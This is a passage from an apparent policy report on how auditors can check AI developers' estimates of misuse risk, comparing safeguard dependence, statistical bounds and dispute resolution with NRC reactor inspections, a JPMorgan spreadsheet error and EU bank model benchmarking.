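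An auditor who assumes full dependence everywhere would give a developer no credit for adding a different kind of safeguard. The developer might then have little reason to pay for staff reviews, even if reviewers catch attacks that the automated safeguards miss. The auditor should therefore present full dependence as an upper bound on risk and replace it when measurements become available. If tests show that reviewers stop half of the attacks that defeat both the refusals and the filter, the auditor can halve the estimate for that path.

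## Finding errors that understate risk

An auditor who finds that a developer has overstated a dependency can often record the mistake and move on, because a system that passes despite a conservative error would also pass without it. A non-conservative error, such as understating a dependency, can let a system pass when it is too dangerous to release.

Conservative errors still cost money, because they can delay a safe system or make a developer pay for safeguards it doesn't need. They can also misdirect effort. Suppose a developer can halve the risk on only one of two paths. It estimates the first at 0.10 successful attacks a year and the second at 0.04, so it works on the first. If the true figure for the first is 0.01, the developer has prevented 0.005 attacks a year when it could have prevented 0.02. An auditor should therefore also correct conservative errors when a developer uses its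 model to choose between safeguards.

### Missing scenarios and untested safeguards

Leaving out a scenario makes the developer's risk estimate too low. An auditor can't estimate the risk from a scenario nobody has thought of, but can calculate how much risk missing scenarios could add before the total exceeds the developer's limit. If the developer's total is 0.05 successful attacks a year and its limit is 0.105, missing scenarios can add at most 0.055. If one in fifty unblocked attempts succeeds, three more unblocked attempts a year would add 0.06 and exceed the limit. The developer then has to explain why it is confident that the missing scenarios would produce fewer than three.

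Developers may also credit a safeguard based on its design, without testing it. For example, a developer might assume that its staff would notice half of all attacks and disable the accounts in time. If the staff would actually notice none, the true risk is twice the estimate. Treating safeguards as independent without evidence has a similar effect.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets a useful standard for this kind of credit. Reactor operators sometimes count equipment as available during a test because someone could quickly return it to service. The NRC accepts this only if the action follows a written procedure, takes one or a few simple steps, and needs no diagnosis or repair. Anyone stationed at the equipment for this purpose must stay there throughout the test. By this standard, an AI developer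 could not take credit for staff disabling an account if the staff first had to work out whether its user was carrying out an attack.

### Averages and old data

Attackers can look for a developer's weakest language as well as its weakest product. If a model's refusals fail on 9 of 900 harmful requests in English and 30 of 100 in a less common language, the average failure rate is 3.9%, but an attacker with a translation tool can get past the refusals 30% of the time. The auditor should ask for results by language, product and type of request, and use the highest failure rate for attackers who could find that weakness.

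Old data can overstate or understate risk, because both safeguards and attacks improve. It is most likely to understate risk when the developer has released a more capable model but still uses safeguard test results from the previous one. Each input should therefore have a date and the version of the system it describes. If the developer can't supply both, the auditor should treat the input as unverified.

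### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A developer might try 15 attacks on a safeguard, see none succeed, and enter a failure rate of zero, which makes the risk on every path through that safeguard zero too. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the highest rate consistent with such a result.

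If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a safeguard stops all 15 attacks in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. A safeguard that fails 18% of the time would still stop all 15 attacks in about one in 20 such tests. The result therefore doesn't rule out failure rates below about 18%.

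A simpler version, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Trials with no failures | Highest rate still allowed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Carter and Woolson also rearrange the formula to calculate how many trials a study needs. In the cyberattack example, the safeguards can let through at most 5.3% of attempts. To show this at 95% confidence, the developer needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.053) attempts, rounded up to 56, that all fail. If one gets through, the developer needs 89 attempts in total.

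These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. An auditor may learn little more from 15 rewordings of the same attack than from one attempt. The medical guide also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. If the developer's scoring method misses half of the successful attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 36% after 15 trials with no recorded success.

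The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If a developer spreads 300 attacks evenly over ten languages and none succeeds, the overall success rate is probably below 1%. But each language had only 30 attacks, so the rate in any one language could be as high as 9.5%.

The upper limit is not a best estimate. The same drug-safety paper warns that the rule of three can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. If an auditor needs a single realistic figure, one option is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. After 15 trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is then 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%.

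### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trader in the bank's chief investment office had built the position. The office measured its risk using value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period.

JPMorgan Chase set up a Management Task Force to examine the losses, and the task force reported an error in the spreadsheet behind a new value-at-risk model. The spreadsheet calculated relative changes in hazard rates (a measure of how likely borrowers are to default) and in correlation estimates. The modeller had intended it to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the result by the average of the two, but it divided by their sum.

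Suppose a rate rises from 1% to 3%. The intended formula divides the difference by the average of the two rates, giving (3 − 1) ÷ 2, or 100%. The spreadsheet's formula divides it by their sum, giving (3 − 1) ÷ 4, or 50%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every change and therefore the measured volatility, which is the typical size of the changes. Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) reports that the error lowered the value at risk and that the bank blamed it for part of the loss.

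This kind of error is hard to notice from the results alone because they still rise and fall at the right times. This one also made the position look safer, so the traders had little reason to question it. The employee who used the model reported to its creator, so pointing out a mistake would have been awkward. An independent reviewer could have found the error by recalculating one row by hand.

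When there is little data, a miscount can matter as much as a wrong formula. For example, Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" in its survey of 16 employees.

### Pessimistic baselines that hide a change

An assumption that overstates the total risk can understate a change in it. Suppose a developer has never measured a safeguard and assumes that it fails half the time, when it actually fails 10% of the time. An update then damages the safeguard, and new tests show that it fails 60% of the time. In the table, 100 attacks a year reach the safeguard, and 2% of those it misses succeed.

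| | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Rise | Added successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer's assumption | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 0.2 |
| In reality | 10% | 60% | 50 points | 1.0 |

If the developer investigates only changes that add more than 0.5 attacks a year, it will ignore this one. If the developer had assumed that the safeguard always fails, switching it off would have appeared to add no risk. The NRC's ratings of equipment faults have the same weakness, because a SPAR model that overstates a pump's chance of failing will make the pump's failure look less serious than it is.

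This is a particular problem for AI because, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* by the research organisation GovAI, developers increasingly judge a new model by the risk it adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world in which attackers have no AI. GovAI considers the approach sensible in general, but the result depends on getting the baseline right. In the cyberattack example, the system adds 0.15 successful attacks a year if attackers without AI succeed 0.5% of the time. An analyst who cautiously put that chance at 1.5% would calculate that the system adds only 0.05.

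The same thing happens when the baseline is the developer's previous model. If the developer overestimated what that model could do, the new one will seem to add little. The auditor should use best estimates for both models. If those estimates are too uncertain, a low estimate for the old model and a high one for the new model give a cautious figure for the change.

Even accurate estimates of added risk can hide a steady rise. GovAI warns that small increases can accumulate unnoticed when companies measure their models against their competitors'. A company that compares each model only with its own previous one could make the same mistake. If the first model's risk is 0.05 successful attacks a year and each later release adds 0.02, the third of those releases raises the total to 0.11, above the limit of 0.105. An auditor can prevent this by comparing the total with the limit at every release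 and by keeping one early model as a fixed baseline.

### Underestimates as inspection findings

American reactor operators must assess the risk of maintenance before they take equipment out of service, and then manage that risk, for example by postponing other work. If an operator underestimates the risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can treat that as an inspection finding even if no accident follows. The current procedure is the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026).

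The inspector first screens out minor errors. If an error in the operator's PRA understated the risk, and the operator relied on the result to run the plant or make a decision under its licence, the inspector must assess how serious the error was. For other mistakes in the assessment, the inspector asks whether the real risk was higher than the operator calculated, and whether a correct figure would have required more precautions or put the plant in a higher risk category. If either answer is no, the error is minor. Mistakes that only overstate the risk therefore do not lead to a finding under this procedure.

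The next step is to calculate the risk deficit, which is the correct increase in the chance of core damage minus the increase the operator calculated. Normally the operator redoes its assessment. An NRC risk analyst can make an independent estimate if the inspector doubts the operator's assumptions or software. The NRC rates the deficit using the same colours and boundaries as for equipment problems, except that a deficit below 1 in 10 million is minor. An operator that took other precautions can receive a less severe rating.

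The NRC illustrates the calculation with an invented plant. The operator planned to take a diesel generator and other equipment out of service for up to 100 hours, and calculated that this would raise the chance of core damage by 10 in a million. Its calculation left out maintenance on a battery system and on the switchyard, which connects the plant to the grid. Contractors were also using cranes near the switchyard and could have cut off the plant's outside power. The work then overran by 18 hours.

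The correct increase was 82 in a million. The NRC subtracts the operator's estimate of 10, and then another 1 because operators do not normally have to take precautions against increases below 1 in a million. The resulting deficit of 71 in a million is a yellow finding, the second most serious kind. At the corrected level of risk, the 18 extra hours alone added about 12.5 in a million, more than the operator's entire estimate.

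NRC staff acknowledge that an underestimate may not raise a plant's overall risk much. But they warn that an operator who doesn't know about a risk will not take precautions against it, and may leave equipment out of service longer than necessary. An AI developer that overrates its filter could likewise decide it needs fewer people to review suspicious accounts.

An AI auditor could report a risk deficit too. In the cyberattack example, treating the refusals and the filter as independent creates a deficit of 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 successful attacks a year, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was within its limit. The NRC has established models for calculating a correct figure, but an AI auditor's estimate may be no more reliable than the developer's. The auditor should therefore give the deficit as a range unless both sides agree on the correction.

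When a nuclear plant operator assesses maintenance risk only in words, the NRC uses qualitative criteria to judge an error in the assessment. An auditor of Anthropic's Risk Reports would have to do the same.

### Checks that expose these errors

The simplest check is recalculation, in which the auditor works out the result again from the original inputs without using the developer's spreadsheet. It can raise questions about even a carefully prepared document. In another of the NRC's invented examples, an operator leaves a cooling system out of its assessment for 12 days. The operator's figure is 11.8 in a million per year, which the example converts to 1 in a million for the period, but over 12 days it would come to only about 0.4 in a million. The operator may have assumed a longer period, though the example does not give one. The finding is white with either figure.

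Extreme inputs show whether the parts of a model connect properly. In the cyberattack example, the auditor can work out the right answers in advance:

- With no attempts, there should be no successful attacks.
- With no safeguards, there should be 2 a year.
- With a filter that never works, there should be 0.44.
- With a perfect filter, there should be 0.04, all from exempt accounts.

If switching off the filter doesn't change the total, the spreadsheet may not be using the filter's miss rate, or the developer may already have assumed that the filter always fails.

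Back-testing compares the model with what has happened. The auditor looks for a path in the model that matches each recorded incident and near miss. If there is no such path, the model is missing a scenario. The auditor also compares the number of incidents with the number the model predicts, but severe harms are too rare for this to reveal much. If the true rate is 0.2 successful attacks a year, the chance of a year without one is 82%. If the rate is 0.8, the chance is still 45%, so one year without a successful attack does little to distinguish the two rates. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.105 a year would take about 28 years without a successful attack.

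Earlier steps in the chain happen more often, so they make a better test. For example, a developer that treats its safeguards as independent might expect 2 attempts a year to get past both the refusals and the filter. If its records show 8, the auditor has strong evidence against the model, because if the true average were 2, there would be 8 or more in only about one year in 900. This assumes that the attempts are independent of one another. Eight attempts by one persistent user would be weaker evidence.

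Finally, the auditor can list every assumption and ask whether it overstates or understates the total risk and the effect of any change the developer wants to measure. This table does so for the cyberattack example, where the change is a complete failure of the filter.

| Assumption | Estimated total | Estimated rise if the filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 users a year defeat the refusals, when 20 really do | Too high | Too high |
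| The filter misses 0.8 of their attacks, when it really misses 0.4 | Too high | Too low |
| The filter misses 0.1 of their attacks, when it really misses 0.4 | Too low | Too high |
| Nobody steals the password to an exempt account, when some people do | Too low | Unaffected |

If a developer says its pessimistic assumptions make up for its optimistic ones, the auditor should ask for the calculation. For example, if the developer assumed twice the real number of users who defeat the refusals but a quarter of the filter's real miss rate, its estimate for that path would be half the true figure.

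## Reconciling the two models

Once the auditor and the developer have listed the differences between their models, they reconcile the models by tracing each difference to its causes and deciding, for each cause, which model to change. They don't have to finish with the same number, but they should be able to explain any difference that remains.

### The steps

1. Settle the facts. Someone can simply look up many of the disputed points, such as which products a filter covers. Both sides should agree on these before they argue about probabilities.
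2. Change one assumption at a time in a copy of one model, and recalculate.
3. Attribute the gap to its causes, based on how much each change moves the result.
4. Decide each point on its own evidence.
5. Correct whichever model is wrong, or both.
6. Record what stays open, with each side's value, its reasons, and the evidence that would settle the point.
7. Rerun the decision with the corrected models.

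In the fourth step, the two sides may be tempted to bargain. A developer might accept a higher miss rate for its filter if the auditor accepts a lower estimate of the number of attackers. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) forbids NRC staff to make this kind of trade within a model. They must not leave one estimate too high because they think another is too low, even if the two errors would cancel in the total.

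NRC staff may still enter the most pessimistic value for a factor to show that it can't affect the outcome, as long as they record why. An auditor can settle minor points quickly in the same way.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer and an auditor estimate the yearly damage from ransomware attacks carried out with an AI system. The numbers are invented and unrelated to those in the earlier cyberattack example. The developer's limit is $2 million a year.

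| | Reference model | Detailed analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 200 |
| Share that gets past the safeguards | 20% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Share of those that succeed | 5% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Damage a year | $10 million | $0.5 million |

The auditor's 20% is a standard figure for a system with one safeguard. This developer's system has two, a screen that checks requests and a monitor that checks answers. Each missed 10% of harmful material in separate tests, and the developer multiplied the two rates to get 1%.

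The auditor starts with the developer's records, which show that a quarter of the attempts come through an older programming interface that has the screen but not the monitor. Nobody disputes this once the engineers have checked. The auditor then asks for a test of the two safeguards together. The developer takes 40 attacks that have beaten the screen and tries them on the monitor. It misses 20, so its miss rate for attacks that beat the screen is half, not a tenth.

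The auditor can now move from the developer's result to the reference model's result in four steps.

| Cumulative change | Share that gets past | Damage a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed analysis as submitted | 1% | $0.5 million | |
| The monitor misses half of what the screen missed | 5% | $2.5 million | $2.0 million |
| A quarter of attempts face only the screen | 6.25% | $3.125 million | $0.625 million |
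| The monitor gets no credit at all | 10% | $5 million | $1.875 million |
| The screen misses 20% instead of 10% | 20% | $10 million | $5 million |

The 6.25% comes from 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 10%. The evidence supports the first two changes but not the last two, because the monitor does stop some attacks and the screen's measured miss rate is 10%. The best estimate is therefore $3.125 million a year, which is higher than the developer's figure and lower than the auditor's.

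The auditor's model was further off in dollars, with its errors accounting for $6.875 million of the $9.5 million gap. But the developer's was further off proportionally, because its estimate was too low by a factor of 6.25, while the auditor's was too high by a factor of 3.2. The auditor should report both comparisons, since either side could pick the one that makes its model look better.

#### The order of the changes

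In the table, the dependency between the safeguards adds $2.0 million and the unmonitored channel adds $0.625 million. If the auditor had corrected the channel first, the share getting past the safeguards would have been 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% = 3.25%, or $1.625 million a year. The channel would then have added $1.125 million and the dependency $1.5 million.

| Cause | Added if dependency comes first | Added if channel comes first | Average |
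|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $1.75 million |
| Channel | $0.625 million | $1.125 million | $0.875 million |
| Total | $2.625 million | $2.625 million | $2.625 million |

The split changes because the two causes overlap. The dependency matters only where both safeguards operate, so once the model includes the unmonitored channel, the dependency affects three quarters of the attempts instead of all of them.

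Neither order is more correct, and a developer that wanted to play down the dependency could choose the order that makes it look smaller. Averaging the results over every possible order removes that choice, and game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The number of orders grows quickly, from two for two causes to 720 for six, so an auditor with many causes should group them or use a computer.

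The averages show how much each cause contributed to the developer's underestimate, but not how much a repair would save. For example, adding the monitor to the old interface would reduce the damage from $3.125 million to $2.5 million a year, a saving of $0.625 million rather than the $0.875 million in the last column. To assess a repair, the auditor has to run the corrected model with and without it.

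#### Correcting both models and deciding again

The developer should add the old interface to its model and replace the monitor's 10% miss rate with the conditional rate of 50%. The auditor should change the reference model's structure so that it can represent a second safeguard and channels that lack one, because other developers may have both. The auditor should use the screen's 10% miss rate in this audit but, because it describes one developer's product, keep the standard 20% until there are results from several developers.

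The correction changes the decision, because the developer's original figure was a quarter of the limit and the corrected one is more than one and a half times the limit. The auditor's original figure would have led to the same decision as the corrected one, but it would have suggested that the developer had to cut the risk by 80%, when the required cut is 36%.

To meet the limit, the safeguards can let through at most 4% of attempts. Extending the monitor to the old interface would still let 5% through, so the developer would also have to improve the monitor until it misses at most 40% of the attempts the screen missed. If the old interface stays unmonitored, the monitor can miss at most 20%. The original analysis would have given the developer no reason to extend or improve the monitor.

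### How the NRC settles a dispute

The NRC follows a similar process when an operator disputes how serious an equipment fault was. It rates faults by how much they add to the risk of core damage, from green (below 1 in a million per year) through white and yellow to red (above 100 in a million per year).

A panel of NRC managers first agrees on a preliminary rating, following the agency's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process*. The operator can then reply in writing or ask for a conference, normally within 30 days, to give its own view of the facts and assumptions. The panel makes the final decision, and the operator has 30 days to appeal on limited grounds. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

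NRC staff are solely responsible for the result, and the NRC does not regard the process as a negotiation. Staff must still consider the operator's information and explain their reasons. If two risk models give different results, staff should have a reasonable understanding of the main causes before choosing between the models. When staff share the preliminary result, they should also tell the operator, when appropriate, what information might change it.

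#### A failed generator at Robinson

In October 2012, a backup diesel generator at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina overheated and shut down during a test because its radiator's drive belts had failed. The operator accepted that it had broken maintenance rules but disagreed with the NRC about the risk. The NRC's *H.B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2013) gives both sides' figures.

| Estimate | Added risk of core damage | Rating |
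|---|---|---|
| NRC, preliminary | 9.94 in a million | White |
| Operator | 0.65 in a million | Green |
| NRC, final | 2.86 in a million | White |
| Operator's model with the NRC's recovery figures | 2.59 in a million | White |

The NRC's preliminary estimate assumed that nobody could recover from the generator's failure. At the conference in August 2013, the operator argued that staff could repair the belts with simple tools and keep the reactor cool by hand in the meantime. The NRC agreed that some credit for recovery was justified and used the operator's event tree to calculate it. But the two still disagreed about recovery after a fire, which was the source of nearly all the risk. The operator estimated that recovery would fail about 8% of the time, and the NRC estimated 26%.

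NRC staff traced this difference through the tree. For two of the three manual actions, they calculated higher error rates than the operator but accepted the operator's values. For the third, restarting a steam-driven pump that had tripped, the operator put the chance of failure at 0.0059 and the NRC at 0.362, about 60 times higher. The operator was relying on a test procedure that the plant's emergency procedures never mentioned, and there were no instructions at the pump. The NRC also rejected the operator's figure for repairing the generator after a fire because it was more optimistic than the industry average for better-maintained generators.

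The last row of the table is the most useful to an auditor. When NRC staff put their own recovery figures into the operator's model, the result rose from 0.65 to 2.59 in a million, which closed almost nine tenths of the gap. Some of that rise may come from a smaller correction, because the operator had also reduced its estimate to account for time when the plant is not running, although the plant had been at full power throughout. Putting the operator's recovery figures into the NRC's model would lower the NRC's final estimate to about 0.86 in a million, which is green, if that estimate changes in proportion to the chance that recovery fails. The rating therefore depended on the recovery figures, whichever model the NRC used.

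The operator and the NRC also never fully agreed on whether an explosive electrical fault in one cabinet could damage cables outside it. The operator said it could not, but the NRC thought industry guidance didn't support ruling it out. With the NRC's recovery figures, the operator's model gave 2.59 in a million without this damage path and 4.46 in a million with it. Both results are in the white range, so the NRC left the path out of its final estimate.

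The NRC's explanation lets an outsider see exactly where the agency relied on judgement, but it doesn't prove the agency was right. The 0.362 came from a standard scoring method for human error, not from records of people restarting such pumps, and the NRC was deciding a dispute about its own estimate.

#### A dropped stator in Arkansas

Corrections can also change a rating. In March 2013, a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One and dropped a 525-ton part of a generator, damaging equipment at both of the plant's reactors. For the first reactor, the NRC's preliminary risk estimate was 380 in a million, which is rated red, and the operator's was 4.8 in a million, which is rated white. The final estimate, in the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014), was 60 in a million, which is rated yellow.

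Two corrections accounted for much of the change. The NRC had assumed that the core would be uncovered after 96 hours and that workers would need 144 hours (six days) to restore outside power. The operator put the time to core uncovery at 115 hours and showed that its workers had made a temporary connection in about 106 hours (4.4 days). With both corrections, workers would have had time to save the core. If these times were fixed, neither correction alone would have been enough.

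The NRC reported that the longer time to uncover the core reduced its estimate to 260 in a million, and that credit for restoring power then reduced it to 60. If the two changes had been made in the opposite order, each might have accounted for a different share of the reduction.

The operator put the chance of restoring power at 97%, but the NRC used 90% because workers in a real blackout would have faced heat, poor lighting and more stress. The NRC gave no extra credit for a separate plan to power a water pump, because that plan also relied on temporary cables from outside the plant. These decisions explain only part of the remaining gap. A 10% chance of failure is about 3.3 times as high as 3%, while the final estimates differ by a factor of 12.5, and the NRC did not break down the rest.

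For the second reactor, the operator asked for credit for reconnecting one electrical supply, but the NRC's model already included this, and the rating stayed yellow. Before accepting any new credit, an auditor should check whether the model already includes the safeguard, to avoid counting it twice.

#### Evidence prepared for a dispute

An operator has a reason to look harder for errors that overstate the risk than for errors that understate it. In October 2023, the NRC gave a preliminary yellow rating to a fuel leak on a generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Dominion Energy's *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (2023) includes a consultants' report whose scope covers refinements "to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk". The main refinement added portable pumps and generators that the plant had acquired after the Fukushima accident but never included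 in its PRA.

The request may well have been justified, because the equipment existed and procedures covered its use. Some of the consultants' assumptions were also more cautious than the NRC's, such as counting 169 days of exposure to the fault instead of 162. The NRC (2023) made the final rating white in December. According to Newsday (2023), it did so after Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency.

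But the consultants made their changes only for this case, not in the plant's permanent model. An auditor should ask a developer in the same position to put any new credit for equipment into its permanent model, so that the model also accounts for that equipment breaking. The auditor should also ask whether anyone looked for corrections that would raise the estimate.

The NRC still uses this process. In June 2026 it issued another white finding to V.C. Summer, over maintenance of a valve linkage, according to NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (2026).

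### Agreeing on methods across an industry

Resolving a dispute over one fault settles a few numbers at one plant, but the same disagreement can return at the next. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, therefore worked together on the technical issues they thought most influenced core damage frequencies in both SPAR and operators' models. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) describes three such issues.

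The first was failures of support systems, such as cooling water, that both shut the reactor down and weaken the equipment needed to keep it safe. Complete failures are so rare that the records can give only an upper bound on their frequency. EPRI, the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory agreed to estimate the frequency with fault trees and chose a preferred way to build them. They did not agree on three narrower points:

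- how to estimate common-cause failure rates
- how to measure the importance of a component that can both start an accident and help to stop it
- how to allow for weeds, ice and debris in water drawn from rivers and lakes

The results still differed at first under the agreed method. When the laboratory applied it to SPAR models, the frequencies were typically higher than the industry's, mainly because of common-cause failures. At a few plants, these frequencies led to core damage frequencies that Schroeder and colleagues call unacceptable. The NRC began to look for excess conservatism in the common-cause data, and a forthcoming update was likely to halve the calculated rates. An implausible result is a good reason to check the inputs, but an auditor who checks only the inputs behind high results will miss errors that understate risk.

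The second issue was the loss of outside power. In SPAR models, workers could not restore power once the plant's batteries had run down, because the breakers need battery power to operate. Many operators' models included some chance that workers could. This difference alone could cause large differences in core damage frequency, especially at plants whose batteries last less than three hours. A crude way of combining generator failures with the time needed to restore power could also overstate the risk more than tenfold.

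The industry wrote a guide to best practice, and the laboratory began changing the SPAR models to follow it. The revised models have separate event trees for five sources of power loss, from faults inside the plant to extreme weather, and a correction for the timing of generator failures. Some changes, such as including equipment that fails after the power returns, could raise the estimates.

The third issue was whether pumps could keep cooling the core of a boiling-water reactor after its containment had failed. Many operators assumed they could. SPAR models had traditionally given no credit for this, though some newer versions gave a little.

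The work was slow, and by April 2013 the laboratory had finished the changes to the modeling of power loss and support systems in only some of the SPAR models. EPRI had moved on to other priorities, so the 2013 project dealt only with problems in the NRC's own models.

Auditors who check several AI developers could save time in the same way, because every developer will raise the questions of how to count an attempt and what evidence earns credit for a second safeguard. An agreed method can still be wrong, so the people who agree on it should list the points they could not settle, as the NRC and EPRI did.

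### Who has to provide the evidence

NRC staff must justify any rating above green. They don't have to prove every assumption, and may use engineering judgement if it is reasonable and consistent with similar cases. In practice, though, the operator has to support any credit it wants. At Robinson, the NRC gave no credit for recovery until the operator had made a case for it.

This division would suit AI audits, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its safeguards. In the ransomware case, if the auditor had to prove that the monitor often misses what the screen missed, the developer could win the dispute by never testing the two together. So the auditor should use the standard figure, or give no credit, until the developer provides evidence for the safeguard.

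For each scenario the auditor adds, it should have to describe the steps and give a reason to think that someone could complete them. Otherwise, an auditor could make any system fail the audit by adding scenarios without limit, since a developer can't prove that nobody will ever find a new route to harm. If there is no basis for a number, the scenario should go on the list of open points and not in the total.

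How strong the evidence needs to be should depend on the decision. NRC staff accept more uncertainty when they rate a past fault than when the agency changes a licence. Operators have usually corrected the fault already, while a licence change can affect risk for as long as the plant runs. Releasing an AI system is more like changing a licence. If the developer lets people download the model, it can't take the release back. An auditor should therefore expect stronger evidence before a release than when reviewing an incident that is over.

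The NRC can also impose its decision, which few AI auditors can do. If the developer refuses a correction, the auditor can publish both values with the reasons for each, and say whether the choice between them affects the decision.

### When to report a range

An auditor should report an agreed number only if both sides can derive it from the evidence. Otherwise the auditor should report a range, even though the two sides might prefer to use the midpoint of their estimates. In the ransomware case, the midpoint of the original estimates was $5.25 million, which was well above the corrected estimate, and nobody could have named an assumption that led to it. Using the midpoint also favors whichever side started with the more extreme figure.

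The range should come from the open points. The monitor missed 20 of 40 test attacks, which is consistent with a true miss rate between about 34% and 66%, at 95% confidence. These rates give yearly damage of $2.5 million to $3.7 million. The whole range is above the $2 million limit, so more tests of the same monitor would make the estimate more precise but probably wouldn't change the decision.

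The number of attempts is a more serious uncertainty. Both models used 200 a year, so comparing them did not test this figure. With the corrected figures, the damage would reach the limit at 128 attempts a year. If the records support anything from 100 to 300 attempts, the damage is between $1.6 million and $4.7 million, a range that includes the limit. The auditor should then report that range, identify the number of attempts as the cause, and say what evidence would narrow the range, such as a longer period of monitoring.

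An auditor also has to know when to stop. The NRC allows its staff to end a review, state the remaining uncertainties and make a decision based on the best information available. It warns that extra reviews have often taken effort out of proportion to their effect on the rating and on the agency's response. With an AI system, the developer may also replace the model or its safeguards before a long review is finished. If time runs out while the range still includes the limit, the auditor should report that the developer has not shown that the risk is acceptable.

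## How banks, chemical plants and aircraft makers are checked

A dispute between the NRC and a reactor operator over a risk estimate takes months and settles one fault at one plant. Regulators in other industries also depend on risk models made by the companies they oversee, and some have found ways to check many companies at once. Bank supervisors give every bank the same test problem and limit how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirements. British safety researchers reviewed a sample of analyses of one type of accident. In aviation, the US regulator lets some of a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking, an arrangement that failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX.

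### Banks: the same test for everyone

A bank must fund part of its business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The riskier its assets, the more capital it needs. Large banks can calculate the risk with their own models if their supervisor approves. Capital is expensive, so a bank has a reason to prefer a model that gives a low estimate of risk.

EU law requires supervisors to assess banks' risk models every year. The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps by inventing portfolios of investments and asking banks to run their models on them. It then calculates benchmark values and sends them to national supervisors, who can use them to compare each bank with the others (EBA, 2025). Since every bank gets the same portfolios, a bank can't attribute a low result to holding safer investments.

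Each bank also reports what it thinks the portfolio is worth. If two banks report different values, they may have understood the instructions differently, and comparing their risk figures would be of little use. An AI auditor has to check boundary conditions for the same reason.

The 2025 exercise on banks' own market-risk models covered 43 banks in 13 jurisdictions. According to EBA (2026), their results for value at risk varied about as little as they ever have. Results varied more for two measures of rarer losses: stressed value at risk, which uses data from a period of financial crisis, and a measure that covers defaults and downgrades of borrowers. Supervisors had few concerns and considered most of the deviations justified.

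In a separate part of the exercise, banks applied a standard formula instead of their own models, and their results still differed. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) measures the spread by interquartile dispersion, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. The average for the main part of the formula was 8%, which is the dispersion when a quarter of the banks report less than €92 million and a quarter report more than €108 million (16 ÷ 200). The EBA found problems in how banks converted currencies and assigned shares to industries, and supervisors are to look further into seven banks. So an AI auditor who gives every developer the same reference model also needs written rules for the inputs, or the developers will get different answers from it.

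Like any comparison of similar models, benchmarking can't reveal an optimistic assumption that all the banks share. Banks can also get better at the test without improving the models they use for their real investments. In a notice on the previous year's exercise, Hungary's central bank, MNB (2025), attributes the long decline in variability partly to better data and instructions, and partly to banks' "knowledge of the portfolios".

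#### A common test for AI developers

An AI auditor could send every developer a description of the same invented system and ask how many attacks would succeed each year. Suppose the description matches the cyberattack example but gives only separate failure rates for the refusals and the filter. A developer that treats the safeguards as independent will answer 0.08 attacks a year, and one that assumes full dependence will answer about 0.24. The best answer is a range, with a request for a test of the two safeguards together. The auditor would learn how each developer handles dependencies without seeing any confidential data. It could also change some of the cases each year so that developers can't memorize them.

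This tests a developer's method but not its data. A developer could answer every case correctly and still use a wrong miss rate for its own filter. Banks cover this gap with a second check, which compares their models with actual results every day. Losses should exceed a 99% one-day value at risk on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, and a bank with many more such days has to hold extra capital. For AI, this kind of check is practical only for more frequent events, such as attempts that get past the safeguards.

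### A floor under the banks' own figures

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, also limits how much a bank can gain by using its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Under the committee's output floor, the total from the bank's models can't be lower than 72.5% of the total from the standard formulas.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €50 billion under its own models and €100 billion under the standard formulas. With a 72.5% floor, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. If it must hold capital worth 8% of that, it needs €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion. The EU's floor started at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

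The floor limits the damage from an optimistic model even if nobody finds the mistake. But it can also weaken a bank's reason to be careful. The bank in the example could replace safe assets with riskier ones that have the same standard weight, and it would need no extra capital until its own models gave more than €72.5 billion.

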